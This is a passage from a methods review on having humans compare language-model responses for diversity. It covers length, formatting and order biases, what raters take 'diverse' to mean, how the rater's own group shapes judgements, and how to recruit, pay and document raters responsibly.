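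Some of the length effect may be a legitimate preference, because a longer legal answer can cover more issues. Which answer was longer seemed to matter more than how much longer it was. In the original comparisons, lawyers were about as likely to choose the better answer when the two differed by fewer than 337 words as when they differed by more than 961.

Other datasets show weaker effects of length. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), preferred responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, but most pairs were almost equal in length, so length had little chance to influence raters. In the Compar:IA data, a response that was longer by one standard deviation had 8.3% higher odds of winning, after accounting for the model and other features of the text. That would raise a 50% chance of winning to 52%. Among shorter answers, the odds were 44.6% higher, which would raise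 a 50% chance to about 59%.

A preference for length can also do harm. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that preferred responses to clinical cases were systematically longer and tended to be rated lower on accuracy and other qualities important for safety.

In a study of representation, the simplest way to control length is to ask for a fixed number of names. If the prompts don't allow that, researchers can select pairs of similar length and check whether the preference remains, or reverse the length difference in some pairs, as Yang and colleagues did.

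#### Formatting

Zilinskas and colleagues found that bold text was more strongly linked to winning than any other formatting feature. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning when they controlled for the model and other formatting, and 11% higher odds when they also controlled for length and language. The link was weaker when users had continued the conversation before voting. People may pay less attention to formatting as they read more, but users who continue a conversation may also differ from those who don't.

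Adjusting for formatting changed the ranking of some models considerably. Mistral Large fell from third to 24th, and GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. But the adjusted ranking was no closer to the results of capability tests. Better models may format their answers more clearly, in which case the adjustment removes some real differences in quality along with the bias.

Raters also seem to prefer bulleted lists. Gienapp and colleagues converted their comparisons into grades from 1 to 6 for overall quality. Bulleted responses averaged 4.1, essays 3.4 and news-style responses 3.1. These were different texts on the same topics, so the content may explain part of the gap. To isolate formatting, researchers can show some raters the original responses and others the same words as plain text. If the two groups prefer different responses, formatting was responsible for the change.

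#### Confident tone

Chen and colleagues cite research from 2024 showing that people judge assertive responses to be more factual than they are. The current size of this effect is hard to estimate, and its influence on judgements of diversity is even harder to estimate. A rater might credit a response that opens with "Here is a truly global list of leaders" for diversity before reading any names.

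Researchers can test for this by writing confident and cautious introductions to the same list. Raters should see only one version of each list, because seeing both would make the purpose of the test obvious.

#### Fatigue

Gienapp and colleagues gave raters 15 pairs in a session that took about 25 minutes. Agreement was almost identical in the first and second halves of the session (0.19 and 0.20), so there was no sign of fatigue.

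Agreement can miss some kinds of fatigue, though. If tired raters all start choosing the longer response, they will agree as often as before. Repeating an early pair near the end of a long session would help detect this, as would checking whether raters become faster or favour longer responses as they go. The 25-minute result is also weak evidence about projects in which each person rates hundreds of pairs.

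#### Careless raters and chatbots

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of 972 judgements, about 16%, because of incomplete response pairs, failed attention checks or other unusual behaviour, so the figure doesn't measure carelessness alone. Gienapp and colleagues also rejected anyone who finished a questionnaire in under ten minutes, which works out at less than 20 seconds per text.

An attention check needs an answer that nobody could reasonably dispute. Two identical responses work well, because they must be equally diverse and equally helpful. A pair of lists with different ethnic mixes would be a bad check, since it could exclude raters for having an unusual view of diversity.

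Raters can also paste the pair into a chatbot and submit its answer. Gienapp and colleagues checked for chatbot use in a separate task, where people wrote responses. They recorded pasting and keystrokes, saved the text every 300 milliseconds and replayed the writing process. In a pilot study, they caught several people using AI.

Rating is harder to monitor because a rater produces only a click, and there is no good estimate of how often raters use chatbots. Copying text from the page is one warning sign, though some people copy text to translate it or look up a name. Another is a pattern of answers similar to an AI judge's. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* found that three AI models agreed with each other about 80% of the time and with humans about 70%. A rater who almost always agrees with AI models and also favours the second response is worth checking.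 Neither sign proves that a rater used a chatbot, so researchers should not exclude someone on that basis alone.

### How often people repeat their own choice

Even careful raters sometimes change their answers. In October 2026, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reported a small retest in which ten people judged 75 comparisons again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same side in 51 (68%).

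For comparison, someone choosing at random from the five options would pick the original side 40% of the time. All 75 comparisons began with a preference for one side, so a switch to "about the same" counted as a change. Therefore, at most 32% of people reversed their choice, and probably fewer.

A simple calculation shows what this means for a single rating. Suppose a rater has a settled preference for each pair and chooses it with probability p each time. Ignoring ties, the two answers match if the rater chooses the preferred response twice or the other response twice:

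agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If agreement is 0.68, p is 0.8, so a single rating would reflect the person's settled preference about four times out of five. This estimate is rough because it treats every change as a reversal and assumes that all pairs are equally difficult.

Two people with exactly the same preferences would therefore also disagree on about a third of pairs, because neither is perfectly consistent. When two of three raters prefer one response, the third may have a different view of diversity or may just have been inconsistent on that pair. A researcher can't tell which from one rating, so a study needs a pattern across many pairs to show that a group of raters sees diversity differently.

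The retest covered only 75 comparisons, so the margin of error is at least 11 percentage points either way, and the gap between "much better" and "slightly better" could be due to chance. Participants were also choosing which answer to their own question they would rather receive, so the result may not apply to judgements of diversity. Those might be more stable, because raters can look at the same names again, or less stable, if raters have never thought about what "diversity" means.

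### A checklist for 200 prompts

The numbers here are rules of thumb for a study with one new system and one baseline.

- Use about 80 template prompts, 80 real requests and 40 prompts for which a more varied answer would be wrong. Report the three sets separately.
- Choose a baseline that answers nearly every prompt.
- Ask both systems for the same number of names where possible, and show both responses in the same format.
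- Use a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. After a tie, ask whether both responses were good or both were poor.
- Show each pair in one order to half its raters and in the other order to the rest.
- Have about a quarter of raters answer only one of the two questions, to measure spill-over.
- Limit sessions to about 15 pairs, in random order, and include one pair of identical responses in each.
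- Ask raters to judge at least 20 of the pairs again a few days later.
- Write down the rules for excluding raters before collecting any data, then report the results with and without the people excluded.

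## Asking about diversity: what raters take the word to mean

A study can control length, formatting and order and still produce muddled results if raters understand the question differently. Lahoti and colleagues asked raters which response had greater diversity of people and cultures, a question that two careful raters could answer in opposite ways without either being wrong.

### Three meanings and two lists

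"Diverse" has at least three common meanings:

- Equal shares. A list is more diverse the more evenly it divides between groups, which is what entropy measures.
- A match with a population. A good list has the same mix of groups as a country, a profession or some other population, which is what the parity score measures.
- The presence of groups that are usually left out. What counts is how many people from those groups appear.

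The table compares two lists of ten people under each meaning of "diversity", first for gender and then for ethnicity. List A has five men and five women, all White. List B has eight men and two women, with two people from each of five ethnic groups, one of which is White. The country in the fourth row is 90% White, and the other four groups make up 2.5% each.

| What the rater looks for | List A | List B | More diverse |
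|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of men and women (entropy) | 1.00 | 0.72 | A |
| Equal shares of ethnic groups (entropy) | 0 | 2.32 | B |
| Match with a profession that is 80% men (parity) | 0.70 | 1.00 | B |
| Match with a country that is 90% White (parity) | 0.90 | 0.30 | A |
| Number of women | 5 | 2 | A |
| Number of people from ethnic minorities | 0 | 8 | B |

Each list wins three times. Even two raters who care only about gender will disagree if one wants equal shares and the other wants shares that match the profession. Few people would call an all-White list more diverse, even in a country that is 90% White, so "representative" is probably a better word for matching a population.

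Judging diversity by equal shares often favours the same list as judging it by the presence of left-out groups, but not always. A list of nine Black musicians and one White musician has the same entropy (0.47 bits) as a list of nine White musicians and one Black musician, but a rater who looks for minorities would find the first list much more diverse.

### Which meaning people use

Abascal, Xu and Baldassarri (2021), in *People use both heterogeneity and minority representation to evaluate diversity*, tested these two meanings against each other in an experiment that is the closest psychological parallel to side-by-side rating. They recruited 1,803 White, Black, Latino and Asian American adults in roughly equal numbers and showed each of them four pairs of imaginary neighbourhoods. One neighbourhood might be 70% White, 28% Black and 2% Latino, and the other 70% Black, 28% Latino and 2% Asian.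 Participants rated each neighbourhood's diversity from 1 to 7 and chose the more diverse one in each pair.

Evenness affected ratings most. On average, participants rated neighbourhoods with a 50/48/2 split 1.06 points higher than those with a 90/8/2 split. When the percentages were the same, they also rated neighbourhoods higher if the largest group was Latino (by 0.23 points), Asian (0.18) or Black (0.15) than if it was White.

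Participants differed a good deal in how they judged diversity. Evenness affected White participants' ratings more than other participants' ratings, and which group was largest did not affect White participants' ratings on average. Black, Asian and Latino participants gave higher diversity ratings when their own group was the largest than when White people were, by 0.35, 0.33 and 0.28 points respectively.

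White participants' ratings varied with their politics. Those who strongly favoured affirmative action, or wanted more immigration, rated neighbourhoods with a Black majority or plurality as more diverse than similar White ones, while those with conservative views on these issues rated them as less diverse. These opposite tendencies cancelled out, giving an average difference of zero for White participants. The same could happen with the average diversity score in a study of chatbots.

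People also seem to judge a group's diversity against the profession it comes from. In *Contextual Influences on Individual Targets' Perceived Contributions to Group Diversity* (Geerling and Chen, 2024), 160 participants looked at the same 20 faces. Half believed they were seeing American workers in general, and half believed they were seeing elementary school teachers, most of whom are White women. Participants then rated how much other people would add to the group's diversity. Those who believed they were seeing teachers rated White women as adding less than the other half did.

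A woman's name may raise the perceived diversity of a list of CEOs more than that of a list of nurses. For prompts built from templates, a score averaged over many professions therefore combines judgements made against different standards.

Geerling and Chen also tried to control which standard people used. In their last experiment, 216 participants judged a group of teachers who were mostly White men, and the instructions drew attention either to that group or to the profession as a whole. The instructions made no detectable difference, so telling raters which population to have in mind may not be enough to control which standard they use.

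### Leaving the word undefined

Lahoti and colleagues left "diversity" undefined to avoid introducing bias, and they considered defining an ideally diverse response beyond the scope of their paper.

There is a good case for letting raters decide what "diversity" means. A definition written in California might list the racial categories of the American census, which would not suit raters in Latin America, Southeast Asia and Central Europe. Caste, religion, language or region may matter more to them. Developers also often want to know whether ordinary people would see a response as diverse, and an open question comes closer to measuring that.

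An open question lets each rater choose the definition of diversity, and people may choose one that suits them. *The Ever-Expanding Definition of "Diversity"*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment by Miguel Unzueta, a psychologist at UCLA, and colleagues. About 300 people, mostly students and staff at the university, saw a company profile listing how many employees came from each of four racial groups and four occupations. Some companies were mostly White but had a wide mix of occupations. Whether people called a company diverse depended partly on their social dominance orientation, a measure of how comfortable someone is with some groups ranking above others.

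Small changes in what raters are thinking about can also shift their answers. In five experiments with 3,234 participants, Nguyen (2021) found that both White and Latino participants rated an organisation as less diverse when something drew their attention to the groups it lacked. The examples researchers give raters could have a similar effect. If every example of a diverse response balances men and women, raters may reasonably conclude that the question is about gender.

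The 2023 wording also combines people and cultures in one question, which is a problem because raters could give only one answer for both. A list of ten American CEOs from five ethnic groups, for example, has a varied set of people but arguably only one business culture.

### Naming one attribute at a time

Researchers can instead ask raters a narrower question, such as which list has a more even balance of men and women. The best evidence on this approach comes from generated images. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025), people compared two sets of images side by side and said which was more diverse.

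They began with a test for which they had decided the right answers in advance. One set might contain roses in eight colours, and another eight kinds of red flower. If the question is about colour, the roses should win. The researchers tried three versions of the question on ten subjects of this kind, including chairs, buildings and animals:

| Version of the question | Accuracy, sets of four | Accuracy, sets of eight |
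|---|---|---|
| Which set is more diverse? | 30.0% | 26.7% |
| Which set is more diverse in a named attribute, such as colour? | 82.5% | 53.3% |
| The same, after counting the colours in each set | – | 77.9% |

The researchers describe raters' accuracy as chance level when no attribute was named. Part of the gap between accuracy with and without a named attribute arises because the researchers marked the answers against an attribute they had not told the raters about. Someone who saw more variety in eight kinds of red flower than in eight colours of rose had a sensible opinion but was marked wrong. The low score means that the researchers could not have predicted which kind of diversity people would judge, not that people are bad at judging diversity.

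Naming the attribute was enough for sets of four images, but with eight images raters did much better if they counted first. Lists of ten names are closer in size to the sets of eight, so counting first might help there too.

The researchers then used the version with counting to compare five image models on 86 subjects, such as the colour of apples and the style of chairs. Five raters judged each pair of sets, taking about 32 seconds per comparison. Krippendorff's alpha was above 0.8 for every pair of models, compared with 0.19 for the raw comparisons of written answers that Gienapp and colleagues collected. Part of the difference is due to what the raters judged rather than the question they were asked, since it is much easier to agree on the colour of an apple than on whether a text covers more aspects of a topic. This version also combined a named attribute with a counting step, so the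 high alpha doesn't show how much either one contributed.

Albuquerque and colleagues deliberately left people out of their prompts, although they suggest that the method could measure demographic diversity in future. That would be harder because raters would have to know who the people in a list of names are, or guess, to count ethnicities, whereas anyone with normal vision can count colours. Even in the image study, human raters and Google's Gemini models gave similar answers except on architectural styles, and the researchers suspected that judging these depends heavily on cultural background. Noting each person's nationality would help raters count, but it would also steer them towards judging diversity by nationality.

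High agreement can also hide a lack of diversity in other attributes. If raters are asked only about gender, they will agree that List A is more diverse than List B, even though everyone on List A is White. The researchers have decided which kind of diversity matters, and the raters are only checking for it. If an attribute is easy to look up, there may be little point in asking people about it.

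It makes sense to ask raters which response they consider more diverse, then have them compare gender, ethnicity and country separately. The open question should come first because, as Nguyen's results suggest, the narrower ones could draw raters' attention to missing groups. Researchers can then check which attributes best predict the overall verdicts, and whether these differ between raters. If most raters in one country judge diversity by gender and most in another by nationality, the separate comparisons can reveal that difference, whereas the open question alone would show only that the raters disagreed.

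### Does the viewer's own group matter?

In the neighbourhood experiment, as in earlier experiments with photographs, people saw more diversity when their own group was well represented. Bauman, Trawalter and Unzueta (2014), in *Diverse According to Whom?*, argue that people look for members of their own group to judge whether they could expect fair treatment themselves.

Pacific Standard's *Diversity Is in the Eye of the Beholder* describes the first of three experiments, in which 1,899 participants aged 18 to 91 saw headshots of a six-person management team and rated how ethnically diverse it was. One team was all White. The others had four White members and either two Black members, two Asian members, or one of each.

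The first two teams are equally diverse by any measure based on group shares, with an entropy of 0.92 bits each. Black participants nevertheless rated the team with two Asian members as less diverse than the team with two Black members, and Asian participants did the reverse. The effect was stronger among Black participants. In a second experiment, with 1,080 people, the effect disappeared when participants had read about prejudice against the other minority.

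The neighbourhood experiment is independent support because different researchers ran it and used percentages instead of photographs. It also extended the result to Latino participants.

Danbold and Unzueta (2020), in *Drawing the Diversity Line*, asked how many members of a minority an organisation needs before people call it diverse. In seven studies, members of dominant groups set a lower threshold than members of other groups. The researchers traced this to dominant groups' greater reluctance to use equal representation as the standard.

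UCLA Anderson Review's *Diversity* reports that in the first study, 1,074 Black and White participants each judged one of 21 organisations that ranged from entirely White to entirely Black. White participants tended to find an organisation diverse enough at about 25% Black, while Black participants wanted 30–35%. Latino participants set thresholds similar to those of Black participants even though the organisations included no Latino members, so people were not simply favouring their own group.

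The gap also depended on how much threat participants felt to their group's status. Among those who felt little, Black and White participants both set the threshold at around 30%. Among those who felt more, the threshold was 25% for White participants and 35% for Black participants. In another study, White participants set the threshold for Latino representation at 21% overall and Latino participants set it at 28%, but the two groups differed significantly only when Latinos made up just 10% of the qualified candidates.

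These thresholds probably matter less in side-by-side rating, because a rater only has to say which response is more diverse, not whether either is diverse enough. Both Black and White participants thought that diversity peaked at an even split, so both should rate a list with four Black people out of ten as more diverse than a list with two, though they might differ over whether it is "much more" or "slightly more" diverse. The thresholds would matter much more in a study that asked whether a single response was "diverse enough", since Danbold and Unzueta found larger group differences in judgments of sufficient diversity than in descriptive judgments of diversity.

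The effect Bauman and colleagues found is more serious when raters compare two responses. If both responses name seven White musicians, but one adds three Black musicians and the other adds three Asian musicians, which response wins could depend on who the raters are.

All these experiments used faces, organisations or neighbourhoods, not chatbot responses, and nearly all the participants were American. There seems to be no published study of whether raters' own group changes how diverse they find a language model's response. The effect could be weaker for text, because a name often reveals less about ethnicity than a photograph. It could also be stronger, because people are more likely to recognise names from their own country. Testing it would be simple enough. Researchers could write pairs of lists with seven Americans and three people from either Nigeria or Indonesia, then show them to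 raters in both countries. (Whether raters' backgrounds affect their judgements of harmful text is a separate question, with much more evidence.)

### Errors that most viewers share

People also overestimate how many members of a minority they have seen. *Minority salience and the overestimation of individuals from minority groups* (Kardosh, Sklar and colleagues, 2022) reports 12 experiments with 942 participants in the United States and Israel. Scientific American's *People Think Minority Groups Are Bigger Than They Really Are* reports that in one of them, participants saw 20 grids of 100 faces for two seconds each. When 25% of the faces were Black, White participants estimated 43.2% and Black participants estimated 43.4%. Both groups overestimated by almost the same amount, so this error would not make them disagree about which of two responses is more diverse.

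Part of this research is in dispute. In one of the experiments, participants overestimated a Black minority more than a White minority of the same size, which Kardosh and colleagues took as a sign that social expectations play a role. Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals*, repeated the experiment with 199 people and found that the result depended on whether the background behind the faces was white or black. They got the same pattern from 195 people who looked at light and dark grey discs. They accept that people overestimate whatever is rare, but dispute that race has anything to do with it.

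The original researchers stand by their account. In *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, Kardosh and Sklar (2026) cite their own preregistered replication, in which participants again overestimated Black minorities more. They were responding to another explanation, that people who are unsure of a percentage move their guess towards what they expected beforehand. That might explain why guesses about a small minority are too high, but it does not easily explain why participants who saw 45% Black faces gave estimates above 50%.

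For ratings of text, the undisputed part matters more. A rater who skims a list of 20 names may think it has more women than it does. The error should be smaller for ten names that stay on the screen, and raters can avoid it by counting.

Prominence may also mislead people about diversity. Davidai's *From high compensation to perceived representation* reports eight studies with 2,004 participants, in which a few highly paid women or non-White employees made an organisation look more diverse than it was, whatever the observer's own gender or race. One very famous woman on a list of CEOs might have the same effect, though this is a guess.

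### Diversity that nobody asked for

Some people object to the whole exercise. A user who asks for ten influential CEOs may want the ten most influential. If a model replaces some of them with less influential ones to get a more diverse list, it has answered a different question, and the user may not know.

The usual reply is that the prompt leaves a choice open and the model has to make it. Someone who asks for "some CEOs that inspire you" has asked for neither a varied list nor a list of White men. This reply is convincing for vague prompts but much weaker when the user has given a criterion, such as the largest companies by revenue.

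Dhingra points out that one request can involve conflicting aims. Fair representation favours variety, while personalisation favours answers that suit the user's existing tastes, although too much of it can trap people in a narrow range of recommendations. Most of the prompts about CEOs and singers are requests for recommendations, so both aims apply.

A separate question about helpfulness partly captures the objection. If raters find a response more diverse but less helpful, the extra variety may have made it less helpful. If raters were asked only about diversity, that response would count as a success.

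But asking about helpfulness can easily fail to reveal the problem. The rater did not write the prompt and has no use for the answer, so an irrelevant name doesn't affect the rater. Someone who needed to name three CEOs in a presentation on Silicon Valley would notice it at once. Helpfulness ratings also cover everything else about a response. In the Flan-PaLM study, the new method answered many prompts for which the baseline gave no names at all, and a gain that large would hide any annoyance about unrequested variety.

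Unwanted diversity would have been most obvious in the responses to that study's requests for a specific group, such as female musicians, but no human raters judged whether those responses were helpful.

Researchers could get a clearer answer by comparing lists of the same length and format that differ only in the people they name. Any difference in helpfulness would then come from the choice of names. Better still, people could supply their own prompts and say which answer they would rather receive. Researchers should look at the spread of these preferences as well as the average, because a varied list that half of users like and half dislike would average close to zero.

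Helpfulness to the user cannot settle the argument about representation by itself, because part of the case for it concerns people who are not in the conversation, such as scientists whose names never come up. A user may be happy with a list that leaves them out.

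## Recruiting the raters and recording who they are

If people see more diversity where their own group appears, a diversity score depends partly on who gave the ratings. In most studies this is hard to check, because the researchers used few raters and published little about them.

### Who has done the rating

In their 2023 review of 50 papers, Kirk and colleagues found that most studies used fewer than 100 people to guide or evaluate a model. Only nine papers documented their raters well, for instance with a demographic breakdown. The number of raters can also overstate how many people had much influence. In one OpenAI project, five people supplied half the feedback. At least 13 papers relied on their own authors for some of the work, such as writing prompts or judging responses.

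The typical rater in these studies was an English-speaking American aged 25 to 34 with a master's degree, but the raters in some of the best-known projects were quite different. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues) compares several of these projects from the early 2020s. The 28 people who gave most of the feedback in an Anthropic study all lived in the United States, while DeepMind's 533 respondents all lived in the United Kingdom. Of the 19 OpenAI raters who answered questions about themselves, 22% lived in the Philippines, 22% in Bangladesh and 17% in the United States.

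Some developers now publish much more. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta with 3,603 raters in five countries, and lists the raters' pay, the recruitment dates, the quality checks and the targets the researchers missed.

Public leaderboards have far more raters and publish less about them. The *FAQ* of LMArena (also called Arena) describes its voters as "a diverse global community" of enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but gives no figures for age, gender or country. LMArena's *Privacy Policy* lists country, postal code and age among the personal data it covers, so the company could probably publish at least a rough breakdown for some voters.

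Academic practice is uneven too. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) reviews datasets in which people judged how good an argument was. Only eight of the datasets that used crowdworkers came with any demographic information. Across all the datasets, only five teams considered demographic balance when choosing raters.

### What the pool is for

If a researcher can afford 300 raters and is interested in an ethnic group that makes up 12% of the country, how many to recruit from that group depends on what the researcher wants to find out.

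| Aim | Raters from the group | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Speak for the whole country | 36 (12% of 300) | Too few to say much about the group itself |
| Compare four groups | 75 (a quarter of 300) | The raw average no longer describes the country |
| Judge harm to the group | Up to 300 | Says little about what anyone else thinks |

With 36 people, the group has its proper weight in a national average. But about half of them would be women, and if a fifth of those women were under 30, any claim about how young women in the group see diversity would depend on only about four people.

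Equal groups make comparisons more precise, because no group's average depends on a handful of raters. But a group that makes up 12% of the country now supplies 25% of the ratings. To describe the whole country, the researcher has to give each of that group's ratings a weight of 0.48 (12 divided by 25) and adjust the other groups in the same way.

Members of a group may notice stereotypes or omissions in a response that other raters miss. *ModelCitizens* (2025), a study of harmful online content, used the profiles raters had filled in on Prolific, a website for paid research, to separate members of the group a text was about from everyone else. Including some raters from outside the group shows whether the two sets disagree. It is harder to say who is affected by a list of ten inspiring CEOs, because any such list leaves out most of the world's groups.

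A cheaper option is to have a few raters judge on a group's behalf. For *CommunityBench* (2026), three expert raters set their own opinions aside and compared responses against a written profile of an online community. This tests whether a response fits the profile, but the profile may not match what the community would say. Kirk and colleagues warn that raters who put themselves in someone else's place may apply that person's values in a biased way.

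Researchers also have to decide which population their raters should match. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues aimed to match each country's generative AI users rather than all its adults. This choice makes sense for improving a product, but it could miss people who avoid chatbots because the answers never seem to be meant for them.

Even when the pool of raters is diverse, the few who judge a given pair may not be. If three raters drawn at random judge each pair, about 68% of pairs will have no rater from a group that makes up 12% of the pool. Even if the group makes up a quarter of the pool, 42% of pairs will have no rater from it. A researcher who wants to compare groups should therefore show the same pairs to raters from every group.

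### PRISM: 1,500 raters with profiles

PRISM used census-based samples in two countries and roughly balanced participants across regions elsewhere. In November and December 2023, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers through Prolific. They were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. All of them completed a survey about themselves, and 1,396 then talked to language models. The study included 21 models.

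Participants wrote their own prompts. Up to four models responded to the first prompt, and the participant scored each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The researchers could convert these scores into comparisons between responses, although this isn't strictly side-by-side rating. An ID links each score to the participant's survey answers, so other researchers can group the ratings in new ways.

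#### The census samples

For the United Kingdom and the United States, the researchers paid for samples of 300 people each, which Prolific matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Cyberattacks interrupted some participants, and Prolific replaced them before they came back to finish, so the samples grew to 341 people in the UK and 386 in the US. The US sample had a larger share of White and middle-aged people than the census.

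The researchers then selected smaller subsets, of 243 people in the UK and 230 in the US, that matched the census more closely. Some gaps remained because the census share of Black women aged 18 to 24 came to 0.83 of a person and there were no Asian women aged 45 to 54 to select. The researchers matched only on age, gender and ethnicity, so the subsets could still be unrepresentative in education, income or politics.

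#### The rest of the world

Elsewhere, the researchers ran separate recruitment studies for individual countries so that countries with many Prolific workers would not crowd out the others. But they could only recruit people already on the site. About 68% of Prolific's fluent English speakers lived in the US or the UK, and every eligible worker in Africa lived in South Africa. As a result, 78% of PRISM's African-born participants came from South Africa, and 94% of those born in the Middle East came from Israel. No participant lived in India, China or Nigeria. Overall, 65% of participants were White.

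#### How the choice of people changes the winner

Kirk and colleagues ranked the models separately for participants from different regions. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans, a small Llama 2 model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. Chance could explain much of these differences, because PRISM had only 60 participants born in Asia and 118 born in Africa, and the researchers found that random samples of 100 people barely separated the top ten models. People in different regions may also have asked about different things.

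In another, more informative test, the researchers repeatedly drew a small set of people from the US sample, found the model those people rated highest, and calculated how well it would have suited everyone else. Sets of ten people picked poor models more often than sets of 100. All-male sets tended to pick models that suited other participants less well.

The models picked by sets of 100 White people had slightly better average ratings across the whole US sample than those picked by 100 representative people, but they left non-White participants worse off. A researcher who looked only at the overall average would have preferred the all-White raters. Even the most popular model was Americans' first choice only 45% of the time when they saw it alongside other models.

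The models are very old, and the researchers compared existing models instead of training a new one on each set's feedback. The details of the ranking no longer matter, but there is no obvious reason newer models would remove the conflict between the average and the minority.

The researchers also compared PRISM with votes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena) for 14 models that appeared in both. OpenAI's GPT models did much worse in PRISM. The comparison can't separate the effect of the raters from that of the prompts. PRISM's raters were more varied, but they also talked more about values and controversies, while Arena's visitors brought more coding and other practical tasks.

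### When recruitment misses its targets

Higher pay doesn't guarantee a balanced pool. Raters for Community Alignment earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their education and country, compared with £9 in PRISM. Zhang and colleagues gave the recruitment company target shares for age, gender, education and ethnicity, but the final pool was far from those targets. After a second wave of recruitment in autumn 2025, they built subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, which include 2,215 of the 3,603 raters.

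The need for English narrowed the pool further. Raters could judge responses in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi, but they had to read the task instructions and explain their choices in English. The researchers acknowledge that the results may not represent people who live where English is not spoken.

The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the same five countries for a separate survey, using samples that also matched each country's population on education and region. Participants chose between four responses to everyday prompts. A polling company may be a better choice than a data-labelling platform when the sample needs to represent a country's population.

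Small studies can reduce an imbalance by recruiting more raters partway through. *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025) began with 21 raters, then added seven men and seven people aged 50 or older. This made the final pool less skewed, though it was still 60% women.

### What to record

Each rating needs a pseudonymous rater ID, as Kirk and colleagues recommended in their review. Without one, nobody can tell whether 600 ratings came from 200 people or from ten. An ID also lets researchers limit each rater's share of the data. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) capped each rater's contribution at 5% of the judgements.

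It is best to let people describe their own ethnicity and religion, at least in an international study. PRISM's participants used 264 different descriptions of their ethnicity and 137 of their religion. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo sort these into broad categories, but it made mistakes, such as labelling people who answered "american" as White. Two of the researchers then checked the ethnicity categories by hand and agreed on 94% of cases. The researchers published the original answers alongside the categories, so anyone can redo the sorting.

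Every question should include "prefer not to say", and the share who choose it is worth reporting. In PRISM, one person withheld their age, 59 had no recorded religion, and 86 had no recorded ethnicity, some because the researchers could not classify their answers. If people who decline to answer differ from the rest, leaving them out of group comparisons changes the result.

A useful record of raters covers more than demographics. In the neighbourhood experiment, recording only ethnicity would have hidden the political split among White participants. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), which had raters label comments about immigrants, lists the raters' political leanings as a limitation for a similar reason. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand emotions, records raters' personality traits. PRISM also records participants' familiarity with chatbots, and 10%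 had none.

For ratings of diversity, it would also help to ask what raters take "diverse" to mean and how many of the people named in a response they had heard of. These questions, like those about ethnicity and politics, should come after the ratings, because asking them earlier could draw attention to particular groups. Researchers can fill quotas beforehand using the profiles that recruitment sites already hold, but those profiles can be out of date. PRISM accepted only people whose Prolific profiles listed the same country of birth and residence, yet 12% gave two different countries in the survey.

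Researchers also need to explain their choice of raters. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) lists questions for dataset builders, including whether they prioritized certain perspectives and how they found people with those perspectives.

### Consent, the law and pay

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), data on ethnicity, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation belong to special categories. Researchers may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. This restriction still applies after researchers replace names with IDs, as long as they can link the IDs to people. Raters may also reveal sensitive information when they answer an open-ended question about their values, even if the researcher didn't ask for it.

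PRISM's consent form told participants that the researchers would publish their answers without names, and that some demographic information could identify them. Participants had 14 days to withdraw their data. The researchers also promised to handle later removal requests within 30 days of confirming the person's identity. But nobody can recall copies that others have already downloaded, so participants need to understand before they start that publication is hard to undo.

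Pay affects who takes part. Raters earned an average of $9.25 an hour in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) and £10 in *PrivacyAlign* (2026). Because the same rate can be attractive in one country and low in another, a single worldwide rate may attract different kinds of people in different places. Researchers should report the hourly rate and how many people in each group started and finished. PRISM paid only for completed stages, a common practice that disadvantages people with unreliable internet connections.

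### Small groups and privacy

Detailed profiles make people easier to identify. PRISM's six age bands, three genders, eight ethnic categories and ten regions make 1,440 possible combinations, almost as many as its 1,500 participants. Many participants share the most common combinations, but some are probably the only person with theirs.

Even a simple table of rater demographics can identify someone. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* lists the nationalities of its 61 raters, and five countries have one rater each. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) lists combinations of gender, age, ethnicity, education and region. The researchers had removed rare combinations, but some of those that remain have only one rater in each language. If the full data are public, anyone who knows that a colleague took part might be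 able to find that person's ratings.

Researchers can publish a separate table for each characteristic, merge groups of fewer than about ten people, and share full profiles only with people who agree to conditions. However, merging groups loses detail. For some analyses, Kirk and colleagues combined Indigenous and Middle Eastern participants under "Other", so an average for that category describes neither group.

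### Filters that remove the wrong people

Researchers need to exclude careless raters, but the usual filters also change who is in the pool. *PrivacyAlign* accepted only people with a degree, fluent English, at least 200 completed tasks and a 99% approval rate from earlier clients. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) recruited equal numbers of men and women, but all lived in the United States, had degrees and reported no literacy difficulties. A degree requirement removes more people from groups with less access to university. An approval-rate requirement may remove people whose work was rejected by earlier clients because of an unusual opinion.

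*ModelCitizens* accepted raters with approval rates as low as 50% and relied on attention checks instead. This is sensible for a study that needs people from particular communities, provided the checks are good.

Filters based on agreement are the most worrying for judgements of diversity, because they can exclude a perceptive rater as careless. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* found three datasets whose makers had excluded raters for disagreeing with the others.

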